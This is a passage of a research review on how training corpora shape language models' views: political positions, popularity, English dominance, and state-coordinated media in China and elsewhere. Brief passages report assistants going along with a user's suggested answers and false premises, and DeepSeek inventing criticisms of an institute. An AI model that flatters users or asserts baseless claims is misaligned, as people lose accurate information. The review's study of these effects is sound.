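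To measure the models' positions, the researchers used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as a proposal for free childcare three days a week. Each model responded 30 times to each of 72 versions of every statement. The researchers then compared each model's eight policy scores with the eight scores of its training text.

| Model | Training text | Correlation | 95% interval |
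|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Main pretraining mix | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Second-stage mix | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after instruction training | Instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final assistant | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2-11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
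| Pythia-12B | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. Five of the seven rows involve versions of one model, so they are far from independent. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its correlation could be due to chance. The eight policies aren't independent either, because people who want a larger welfare state often want more environmental protection too. A model that had picked up one general outlook would match on several policies at once.

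The four pretraining corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so Olmo 3 would probably have matched Falcon's corpus about as well as its own. Correlation also doesn't measure overall strength, so a model with opinions half as strong as those in its corpus could still score a perfect 1. Ceron and colleagues describe their results as associative, not causal. They do note, as suggestive evidence, that most models had their weakest position on law and order, the policy on which most of the training text was closest to evenly split.

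Errors in the labels add further uncertainty. When the labelling model marked a document as taking a position, it was right 85% of the time on environmental protection but only 69% of the time on law and order. Two human annotators agreed only moderately with each other on some policies. If the labelling model shares the political leaning of the models under study, its errors could also inflate the match between text counts and model answers.

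Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used more data points, 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They searched Dolma for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the Court's decision. Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, both very unlikely to be chance. Neither correlated significantly with the opinions of the 1,500 or more Americans surveyed about each case. This is evidence against the possibility that the model and its corpus match only because both reflect public opinion.

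A larger correlation doesn't always mean a closer match, because two correlations that involve the same model share some of their noise. Xu and colleagues therefore used the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly the corpus and the survey correlate with each other. OLMo matched Dolma significantly better than it matched the public. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama and 0.48 with Democratic voters, but the difference was not significant. GPT-4o also matched Dolma better than it matched the public, although OpenAI has not disclosed its corpus. As with the medical abbreviations, the models seem to match web text in general, whichever collection researchers use.

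Abortion and taxation are partly questions of values, so there is often no expert answer to compare with the models' positions. These studies give some reason to think that models absorb the balance of opinion in their training text, but they can't show whether models favor that balance over the views of specialists.

### Separating frequency from fame

The effect of how often a subject appears in text is especially hard to separate from the effect of how famous it is. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), which tests how well models diagnose rare diseases, does not separate the two. Models diagnose the less rare diseases more accurately, but those diseases are also more famous and presumably have more training text.

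With an open corpus, researchers can at least measure the text directly. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train Olmo 3. They then repeatedly asked two of the models which of two names was more popular, and ranked the names from each model's answers. The rankings correlated with the counts at 0.74 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.80 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

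The study's choice of names makes these figures look stronger than they are. From 5,000 candidates of each type, it kept only the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. A model can get a high score on such a set just by telling famous names from obscure ones. The larger model's correlation was 0.51 within the famous group and 0.31 within the obscure group.

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow the training text more closely than they follow real-world popularity, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Their main results don't quite establish this, because they show how well the counts match the models' rankings (0.80 for the larger model) and page views (0.76), but not how well the models' rankings match page views. A question about popularity is also close to a question about frequency, so we can't infer much about disputes over facts from a good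 match.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tried to separate fame from truth with multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its right answer the same and changed only how famous the three wrong options were. In the hardest version, where every wrong option was more famous than the right one, they found a correlation of about −0.86 between being correct and choosing a famous option. But even a model that guessed at random would show a strongly negative correlation in this version, because every wrong answer is also a more famous one.

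Accuracy is a fairer measure, and the study reports it for questions that take several steps to answer:

| Model | Wrong options less famous | Wrong options chosen at random | Wrong options more famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 41.0% | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 30.9% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.0% | 29.3% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 62.8% | 55.4% |
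| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |

Famous wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the two large commercial models by about nine percentage points compared with obscure wrong answers, but did not lower the accuracy of the four small models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous options are sometimes easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question, which could hide an effect of fame on the small models. The large models' drop suggests that fame can lead a model to miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. However, the study measured fame by Wikipedia page views, and nobody outside the two companies can check whether the famous names were also frequent in the training text.

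## Comparing languages: English dominance and state-coordinated media

Most of the evidence so far comes from models trained and questioned in English. With a multilingual model, researchers can also compare answers to the same question in two languages. Each language has its own newspapers, specialists and censors, so a difference between the answers is a clue to which text the model learned from. The amount of text in each language also affects how much weight its specialists can get.

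### How much of the text is English

English was the main language of 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026). The official count uses only the first language that Common Crawl's software detects on a page, although the software can detect up to three. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 35.9% of pages were in English only and another 25.0% combined English with another language, so English appeared on about 61% of pages.

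Common Crawl describes English as overrepresented in its archive, and in December 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses for it to crawl. Developers have usually raised the English share further when choosing training text from the archive. In the table below, the figures for speakers and shared datasets come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), and those for the two models come from *MEXA* (2024).

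| What is counted | English share |
|---|---|
| Speakers worldwide | 18.5% |
| Common Crawl pages, July 2026 | 40.6% |
| Datasets on the sharing site Hugging Face, by volume | 57.4% |
| Llama 2's training text | 89.7% |
| GPT-3's training text | over 92% |

Chinese has 14.3% of the world's speakers but 1.0% of the data volume on Hugging Face, excluding multilingual collections. The language mix of newer models' training data is harder to determine because few developers publish a breakdown. Meta reported that 8% of Llama 3's training tokens were multilingual, a figure that *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) repeats.

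Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the missing language breakdowns of training data from the models' output. They had each base model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identified the language of each passage. English made up a far larger share of the passages from widely used open models than of the pages in Common Crawl. For Llama 2, whose actual language mix is public, the method ranked the languages in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model. These correlations support the ranking of languages more than the exact size of the English share.

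A growing share of English web pages contains text that AI has written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 32.8% of English-only pages contained such text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The gap has widened over time, and differences in page length or site prominence don't explain it.

### English as an internal pivot

The volume of English text may also matter to people who ask in other languages, because models do not seem to keep their languages entirely separate. Wendler and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, a study of Llama 2. A model processes text in a series of layers, and normally only the last one produces output. The researchers applied the output step to earlier layers to see which word was most probable at each point. When the prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the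 French word "fleur", the most probable word in the middle layers was the English "flower", and the Chinese character became the most probable only near the end.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that the middle layers may represent the concept of a flower in a form that belongs to no language but is closest to English, because most of the training text was English. They considered this a more cautious interpretation than saying that the model translates everything into English.

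Later work fits the cautious reading. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found that models trained on a lot of Japanese text used Japanese as well as English in their intermediate processing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same internal machinery was active in all three languages, though separate parts processed the question and set the output language. English was still privileged as the default output language.

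The parts of a model that languages share are useful when they carry knowledge from a language with plenty of text to one with little. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the amount of English. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, prediction in the other languages did not get worse, even with English at 60% of the total. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, so English displaced other text, prediction in the other languages began to worsen once English passed about 40%.

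English also helped languages that are not related to it. For a group of mostly Slavic languages, it was about as useful as Russian until the supporting language made up more than half of the text. These results measure how well a model predicts text and answers test questions, not whose opinion it gives in a dispute. The transfer between languages that lets a Ukrainian speaker benefit from English text about chemistry could also spread English-language misconceptions. A model that has seen little Finnish text about back pain might answer a Finnish question about it by repeating popular American websites.

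### Specialist work in other languages

Some specialist knowledge never appears in English. Amano and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into Non-English-Language Science for the Conservation of Global Biodiversity*, screened 419,679 peer-reviewed papers in 16 languages other than English for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234, compared with 4,412 in English that met the same criteria. Someone who reads only English would miss about 22% of the combined studies.

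The missing studies were unevenly spread. Including them increased geographical coverage by 12% to 25%, especially in regions rich in species, and the number of species covered by 5% to 32%. For a bird that lives in only one country, the best study may be in that country's language. The non-English studies tended to have weaker designs, so if studies are weighted by expertise, they should still count, but less on average than the English ones.

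In an almost entirely English corpus like Olmo 3's, most papers in other languages get no weight, though the corpus may include an English abstract or an English review that cites the result. A multilingual corpus would include more of these papers, but journals that are behind paywalls or exist only on paper would still be missing.

Amano and colleagues studied the literature, not language models, so the harm to a model's answers has to be inferred. Takase and Honda's tests on Japanese give some idea of it. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 32 billion parameters, solved 76% of a set of school mathematics problems in Japanese. Sarashina2.2, with only 3 billion parameters but much more Japanese in its training text, solved 60%. On questions about Japanese culture, the smaller model did better, scoring 52% to the larger model's 27%.

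Reasoning seems to carry over between languages much better than local facts do. Further training on Japanese text raised one Llama model's score on the same mathematics problems from 53% to 60%, but raised its score on the cultural questions from 31% to 58%. Across the models that Takase and Honda compared, cultural scores rose with the logarithm of the computation used to train on Japanese text, while scores on general tests in Japanese rose with total training computation. Each trend explains only about 60% of the variation, partly because the models came from different developers. A specialist finding about a Japanese river or a provision of Japanese law is more like a cultural fact than a mathematics problem, so a model can probably learn it only from text that states it.

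However, local knowledge doesn't always require local text. *Apertus* (2025) describes Swiss models built for many languages. The 70-billion-parameter version beat OLMo 2, an English-centred model with 32 billion parameters, by 57.0% to 50.6% on INCLUDE, a test that covers 44 languages. On CulturalBench, which asks about many cultures in English, Apertus scored 58.1% and OLMo 2 scored 74.8%. English text contains a great deal about other countries, and a model may answer questions about them best in English.

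Results for the newer Apertus models also depend on the test. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter version trails Qwen3.5-9B by 13 points on knowledge tests in English but by only two or three points on multilingual and cultural tests. Comparing the two models only in English would exaggerate the difference for people who use other languages.

### A small case: how much of the web is English?

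The best-known figure for how much of the web is in English is much higher than a specialist estimate. *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technology behind websites, puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic and cultural diversity on the internet, estimates that about 20% of web pages are in English.

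OBDILCI mainly objects that W3Techs assigns only one language to each site, so a company site in English and nine other languages may count only as English. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) reports that 33.7% of the million most visited sites are multilingual, with an average of seven languages each. Counting the monolingual sites too, the average is about three language versions per site.

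These figures show how both percentages could be roughly right. If 100 popular sites have 300 language versions between them, and English is the main language of 49.5 of the sites, the share W3Techs finds, then English accounts for at least 49.5 of the 300 versions, or 17%. The total would rise to about 83 versions, or 28%, if every multilingual site had an English version and none had English as its main language. OBDILCI's recount of popular sites, which allows for several languages per site, gives 22%. Neither method counts pages directly. Common Crawl does, and gives 40.6%, but a crawler doesn't collect a random sample of the web.

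In *A Meta Conversation with AI*, Pimienta (June 2026), who works at OBDILCI, describes a test of 11 AI systems. The systems were first asked what percentage of web pages is in English. All 11 gave W3Techs' figure of 50% first, although W3Techs counts websites, not pages. Five also mentioned OBDILCI in that first answer according to the table of results, or six according to the introduction.

The five systems that mentioned OBDILCI had all been asked in French or Spanish, and none of the five asked in English mentioned it. This pattern came mostly from which system happened to get which language. When Pimienta repeated the test with the languages changed, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity mentioned OBDILCI in English too, directly or indirectly, and ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Qwen still left it out in French. Only Copilot's first answer depended on the language.

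The rest of the conversation is weaker evidence because Pimienta's questions suggested the answers. He told the systems that W3Techs was unreliable and asked for something more scientific, then presented OBDILCI's new preprint and asked whether it closed the debate. Most then accepted the 20% figure. Assistants often go along with a user's suggestion, so their agreement is little evidence of which figure is better. DeepSeek praised OBDILCI in English but called it pseudo-academic in French, with criticisms that Pimienta says had no basis in OBDILCI's publications.

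Pimienta was also testing whether the systems recognised his own institute's figure, which is one group's estimate and not a survey of specialists. Some of these systems search the web before they answer, so the result may reflect search rankings as much as training text. The first answers are still a clear example of systems repeating a common number and leaving out a distinction that specialists care about. A careful answer would have been that half of websites use English as their main language, and that English's share of pages is uncertain and probably lower.

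### State-coordinated text in China

A government can plan the repetition of a message, whereas W3Techs' figure became popular without anyone planning it. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), presents six studies that trace planned repetition in China from official scripts to commercial models' answers. The researchers call news "state-coordinated" if the government scripted or selected it, whichever outlet prints it.

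The study used two collections of articles. The first has 530,694 articles that earlier research had linked to scripts from the central government, all printed in party and commercial newspapers between 2012 and 2022. The second has 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

In their first study, Waight and colleagues looked for this text in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared five-word sequences in its 189 million Chinese documents with the two collections and counted a match when the overlap passed a set threshold. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold and judged that 86% of those from the first collection and 95% from the second involved copying from each other or from a common source.

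The matches came to 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but the comparison is uneven because it counts every page that reuses official phrasing and only the pages that Wikipedia itself hosts. When the researchers searched for reused Wikipedia text in the same way, they matched 0.13% of the documents, which reduces the ratio to about 12.

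The overall share matters less than the share of text on the relevant subject. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate. Under the weighting formula above, official phrasing should therefore have far more influence on a question about a party congress than on one about the weather.

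Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. Most were pages that contained some official language, often next to other material, rather than full reprints. A filter for near-copies would miss many of these pages, and a list of banned state outlets would miss even more. By Goldman's argument, such pages add no evidence beyond the script they repeat.

The second study tested whether commercial models had learned such text. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were common in the state-coordinated articles and rare elsewhere. They gave the models the first ten words of each phrase, at temperature zero, and checked how closely the output matched the last ten. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic reproduced between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. They reproduced common phrases from the rest of Chinese CulturaX at the same rate or a lower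 one.

The official phrases were, if anything, less predictable than the comparison phrases, so the models were probably not just guessing a cliché. But the researchers chose phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise, so the percentages show that the models had seen this kind of text but don't measure how much of it they had memorised.

### Separating scripts from ordinary Chinese text

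Chinese text might be more favourable to China even without a propaganda department, as people often write warmly about their own country. The third study was designed to separate the two effects. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open base model that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its training on one of three sets of documents:

- articles that the government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length
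- ordinary Chinese web pages of similar length, with the state-coordinated ones left out

The researchers then gave every version the same English-language training in following instructions and asked each one 144 questions about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version trained without the extra Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

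The two comparison sets also made the answers more favourable, which suggests that ordinary Chinese text has some effect of its own, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. The other state-controlled news covered similar events in the same years, so the difference in effect between the two kinds of news probably comes from how the scripts were written.

One question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages answered yes. The model trained on unscripted state news answered that China has a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered that it is a democracy. These last two models were each trained on 64,000 articles.

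The effect also appeared in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with the articles' simplified Chinese. English answers shifted too. This pattern is consistent with the model using partly shared mechanisms to process different languages.

Waight and colleagues note that the extra articles came at the end of training, which probably increased their influence, as in the bushfire experiment. Llama 2 had also seen little other Chinese text that could offset the scripts. Their further checks include a replication on Llama 3.1, but they say they don't know how closely any of this resembles the training of a commercial model.

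### From Chinese prompts to 37 countries

Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models, so in their fourth study they asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then read each pair of answers in a single language, translated where needed, and chose the one more favourable to China without knowing which language each answer was originally in. They chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, indistinguishable from chance.

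In a larger version with an AI judge, the answers to the Chinese questions won 68.8% of the comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. They won 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the larger GPT-4o. Correcting for the judge's errors with human labels hardly changed the results. The language made no consistent difference for questions about Britain and the United States, but several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. One would expect this if the models had learned the outlook of official media and not merely to favor the country whose language they were using.

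These comparisons show which answer is more favourable, not which is more accurate. The English answers also draw on sources with interests and blind spots. Finding out which language's answers are closer to careful expert judgment would require comparing both sets with the views of specialists on Chinese politics.

The fifth study repeated the test with real users' questions and found the same pattern. It used 822 Chinese prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. In a separate sample of Chinese political prompts, about half asked the model to write something, such as a school essay or work document, and 30% asked for information or opinions. Some of the slant may therefore return to the web as new text under a human author's name.

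The sixth study covered 37 countries, excluding China, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. In such countries, domestic media are more likely to supply most of the text about the country's politics in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom.

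In countries with less press freedom, models answered more favourably about the country's government and institutions in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or answers were slightly more critical in the national language. The overall pattern did not appear when the models were asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not come from a general tendency to be positive in certain languages. The pattern also held when the national language was compared with Spanish instead of English. When it was compared with Chinese, the pattern held for every model but Claude Sonnet.

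This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many ways, including how much their citizens write online and what they dare to write. Waight and colleagues propose a mechanism in which censorship removes critical text and scripts add favourable text, but the sixth study can't separate the two effects.

Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the media best explains all six results together, though they do not claim that any single study settles the matter. Their measure of state-coordinated text is incomplete, and nobody can observe a commercial model that was trained without such text. They seem to be right about the direction of the effect, and the comparison of scripted and ordinary text is their strongest evidence. The size of the effect in a current model is much less certain, because the main tests used models from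 2023 and 2024. They did replicate three of the studies with the newest models available at publication, and they posted that replication on a companion website.

Direct control over a model appears to be far more powerful than influence through its training text. In a side test, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts. Chinese regulators can tell DeepSeek what its models may output, but they can influence GPT-4o only through its training text.

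Institutions with better motives can influence models in the same way. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training text. Health ministries can meet all three conditions, and a smaller study of national vaccination schedules suggests that official health information also affects models' answers. Specialists who coordinate can therefore also use repetition to influence what models say.

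### State media in 136 countries

Tracing scripts takes years of work on a single country. Counting whole outlets is cruder but can cover most of the world. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large open corpora made from Common Crawl, for the web addresses of state media listed in the State Media Monitor database. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, has 118 million articles in 114 languages.

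"State media" here includes both public broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. Among the English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Some of this rise depends on applying labels from 2025 to every year. For example, the database had recently reclassified the agency that runs Voice of America from independent to controlled. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33% to 82%.

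The ratio of controlled to independent pages jumped twice, for different reasons. In 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In late 2024, the number of independent pages fell to a fraction of its earlier level, while the number of controlled pages changed far less. The researchers attribute this fall to publishers blocking crawlers.

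The change looks smaller as a share of all English pages. State media of both kinds made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these figures by the controlled shares shows that controlled outlets rose only slightly, from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The main change was that careful public broadcasters largely disappeared from new crawls. The researchers acknowledge that a share of news pages would be more informative, but they did not calculate one.

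Even a small share can be lopsided on a particular subject. The researchers collected 215,984 English-language articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine for a case study of controlled outlets. On most of the ten topics related to Crimea, 95% to 99% of the statements they extracted came from the Russian side. The numbers were much closer in the two countries' own languages, with 31,000 Russian articles and 17,951 Ukrainian ones. These counts leave out private newspapers, which also write about Crimea in English.

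State media take up much more of the text in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
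| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Where the controlled share is low, the rest comes mostly from independent broadcasters, but for Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian much of it comes from unlabeled outlets. A high figure in the first column is not always a problem, since the Māori and Scottish Gaelic pages come from independent public broadcasters, which may well be among the most careful writers in those languages. In Turkmen or Khmer, though, there are few alternatives to the government's own account. Asking in such a language could give a user an answer closer to that account than asking in English would, as in the 37-country study, unless the model draws mainly on what it learned from English.

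State outlets supply only 0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, while Waight and colleagues found official phrasing in 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX. The corpora and definitions differ, but most of the gap probably comes from official text that other sites copied or adapted, which a count of state outlets' own pages misses.

Repeated crawls push the count in the other direction. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stays online can enter the corpus many times. When Li and colleagues kept only the latest copy from each web address, the 118 million articles fell to 58 million. English articles fell from 79 million to 21 million, while those in other languages fell only from 39 million to 37 million.

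An average English article therefore appears almost four times. In a sample of 3,000 articles with repeated addresses, 59% of the copies were identical, and the rest had small differences in headers, footers or layout. FineWeb's developers left the copies in because models trained on a version without them performed worse.

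## Testing finished models against specialists and the public

Anyone can question a released model, even if its developer has never published any of the training text, so this method covers the commercial models that most corpus studies leave out. The answers reflect post-training as well as the corpus. However, direct questioning is less useful for identifying causes, because a researcher can find that a model agrees with physicists or college graduates without learning which documents or raters produced the agreement.

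### Famous misconceptions

The best-known test of this kind is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which Joshi and colleagues used in their persona experiments. It has 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people would get wrong because of a false belief, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote them to find false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely.

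With its best prompt, GPT-3 answered 58% of the questions truthfully. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94% of them. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. Only 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse, as the theory above would predict. The biggest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer about glass, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions worded the same way, so strange phrasing probably wasn't the cause.

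The questions were unusually hard for GPT-3 because Lin and colleagues targeted it. They threw out questions it consistently got right, leaving 437, and then wrote 380 more with that experience in mind. Models released soon afterwards scored higher, but still well below the human participant.

Chatbots now seem to do much better on the most famous misconceptions. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a March 2026 analysis for the *Financial Times*, Burn-Murdoch found that chatbots almost never agree that vaccines cause autism or that elections were rigged. A high TruthfulQA score today would be harder to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and a model may have learned them from its training text.

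Testing models on famous misconceptions also reveals little about how they handle obscure ones. By the time a false belief is well known enough to get into a test, many people have written pages explaining why it is false. By contrast, few people had argued against magnet therapy for arthritis, and none of the models with public corpora in Jia and colleagues' medical study denied that it works.

Post-training probably has the same limitation, because developers and raters can correct an error only if they recognise it. Most people are more likely to recognise a myth about vaccines than one about magnets.

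### Questions only an insider would ask

The sociologist Harry Collins has spent 45 years among physicists who look for gravitational waves. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue that models usually give the mainstream answer to technical questions because "the mainstream dominates the internet" in technical fields. In everyday subjects, they say, disreputable views are nearly as common as respectable ones, so developers have to correct the models afterwards. They didn't count any text, but their claim fits the corpus audits above.

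Their results for ChatGPT 5.1 fit it too. They asked five questions about the fine structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but can't derive from theory. Amateurs and fringe scientists have proposed many derivations. ChatGPT answered that no valid formula exists and called a supposed link with the golden ratio a coincidence. Two experts gave its answers average marks of 7.0 and 8.6 out of ten for correctness. But when the researchers uploaded ten fringe papers and told the same model to treat them as authoritative, most of its answers to these questions scored 0.

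Models did worse on two prompts that required inside knowledge. One was a question to a panel of models about whether detectors like LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory, could pick up a symmetrical "breathing" wave. Most answers described how such detectors work in general. Some included suggestions that nobody familiar with the experiment would make, since physicists can't turn a detector of that size or know in advance when a wave will arrive.

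The other prompt was for a journal article announcing that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling towards each other. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models' responses mentioned the problem. None mentioned that LIGO could not have detected the pair. The pair's gravitational waves would have been too low in frequency to match any of the templates researchers use to identify such systems.

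This evidence is weak because it comes from two prompts to a panel of unnamed models, with no comparison group of physicists from other fields, who might have missed the same points. The second prompt presented the discovery as a fact and asked for help writing it up. Models often went along with false assumptions in medical questions, so some models on the panel may have had the relevant knowledge but not used it. Collins and colleagues accept that such prompts fall outside mainstream discussion, and newer models may well do better.

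Their explanation deserves more attention than the test. They argue that scientists learn what to read and what to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, which lets them dismiss a fringe paper without much thought. If so, some of the knowledge needed to weigh papers as an expert would is never written down. A corpus would contain the papers that specialists ignore but often no record that they ignored them, because few people publish rebuttals of papers they didn't think were worth reading.

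An individual specialist isn't always more accurate than a model, though. *EconCausal* (2025), a test of causal reasoning in economics, includes a small comparison with three economists, who each answered ten questions per task. On the task with the largest reported gap, the economists scored 23.3% (7 out of 30), against 50.3% for commercial models and 39.0% for open ones. Its developers warn that this doesn't establish a general ranking. But economists specialise, and a model trained on the whole literature could easily do better than a labour economist on a question about banking.

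Models seem not to reproduce the disagreement among specialists. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared models' answers with those of computer security professionals on the same surveys. The professionals often contradicted one another because they had different experience and worked in different organisations. The models gave moderate answers in line with general best practice, even when researchers told them to play different kinds of expert. The professionals' answers also changed from year to year, while the models' stayed much the same. A user who gets the standard advice from a model may not learn that many practitioners would reject it in their own circumstances.

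### Laypeople, scientists and models

Specialists also differ from other people in how far they trust a finding. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examines generics, the linguists' term for statements that don't specify how many people they apply to, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers showed 18 conclusions from leading psychology and medical journals to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "the study suggests".

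Participants used five-point scales to rate how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. The table shows how ratings of the generic versions differed from laypeople's.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Likelihood of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
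| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

The models were further from the scientists than laypeople were, not between the two groups as one might have expected. When a conclusion was in the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of how widely it applied by about half a point more than laypeople did. The models differed from laypeople in the opposite direction.

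The study doesn't show that the models were wrong. Statins do reduce cardiovascular events, and it is reasonable for a model trained on many trials of them to treat that sentence as credible. Peters and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the strength of the evidence for each conclusion. They also treated 50 chats with the same model as 50 participants, which makes the models' averages look more certain than they are.

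Peters and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee found that models replaced qualified claims with generics when summarising scientific texts. Their new study asked people and models which wording would best report a significant result with a medium effect. Only 6% of people chose the plain generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment"), but ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time, often giving the reason that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as most people did. A model's summary can therefore repeat the specialists' conclusion but omit the limits they put on it.

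Law provides a different comparison, because its textbooks sometimes contradict ordinary intuition. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gave eight models the same cases earlier researchers had given to people. In the textbooks, negligence depends largely on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Laypeople's judgments depend more on whether most others take the precaution, and so did the models'. Another study compared lies about something important to the victim with lies about the basic nature of the transaction. People rated the first kind of lie as more important, yet thought that its victims had consented more. Legal doctrine implies the opposite, but seven of the eight models followed the lay pattern.

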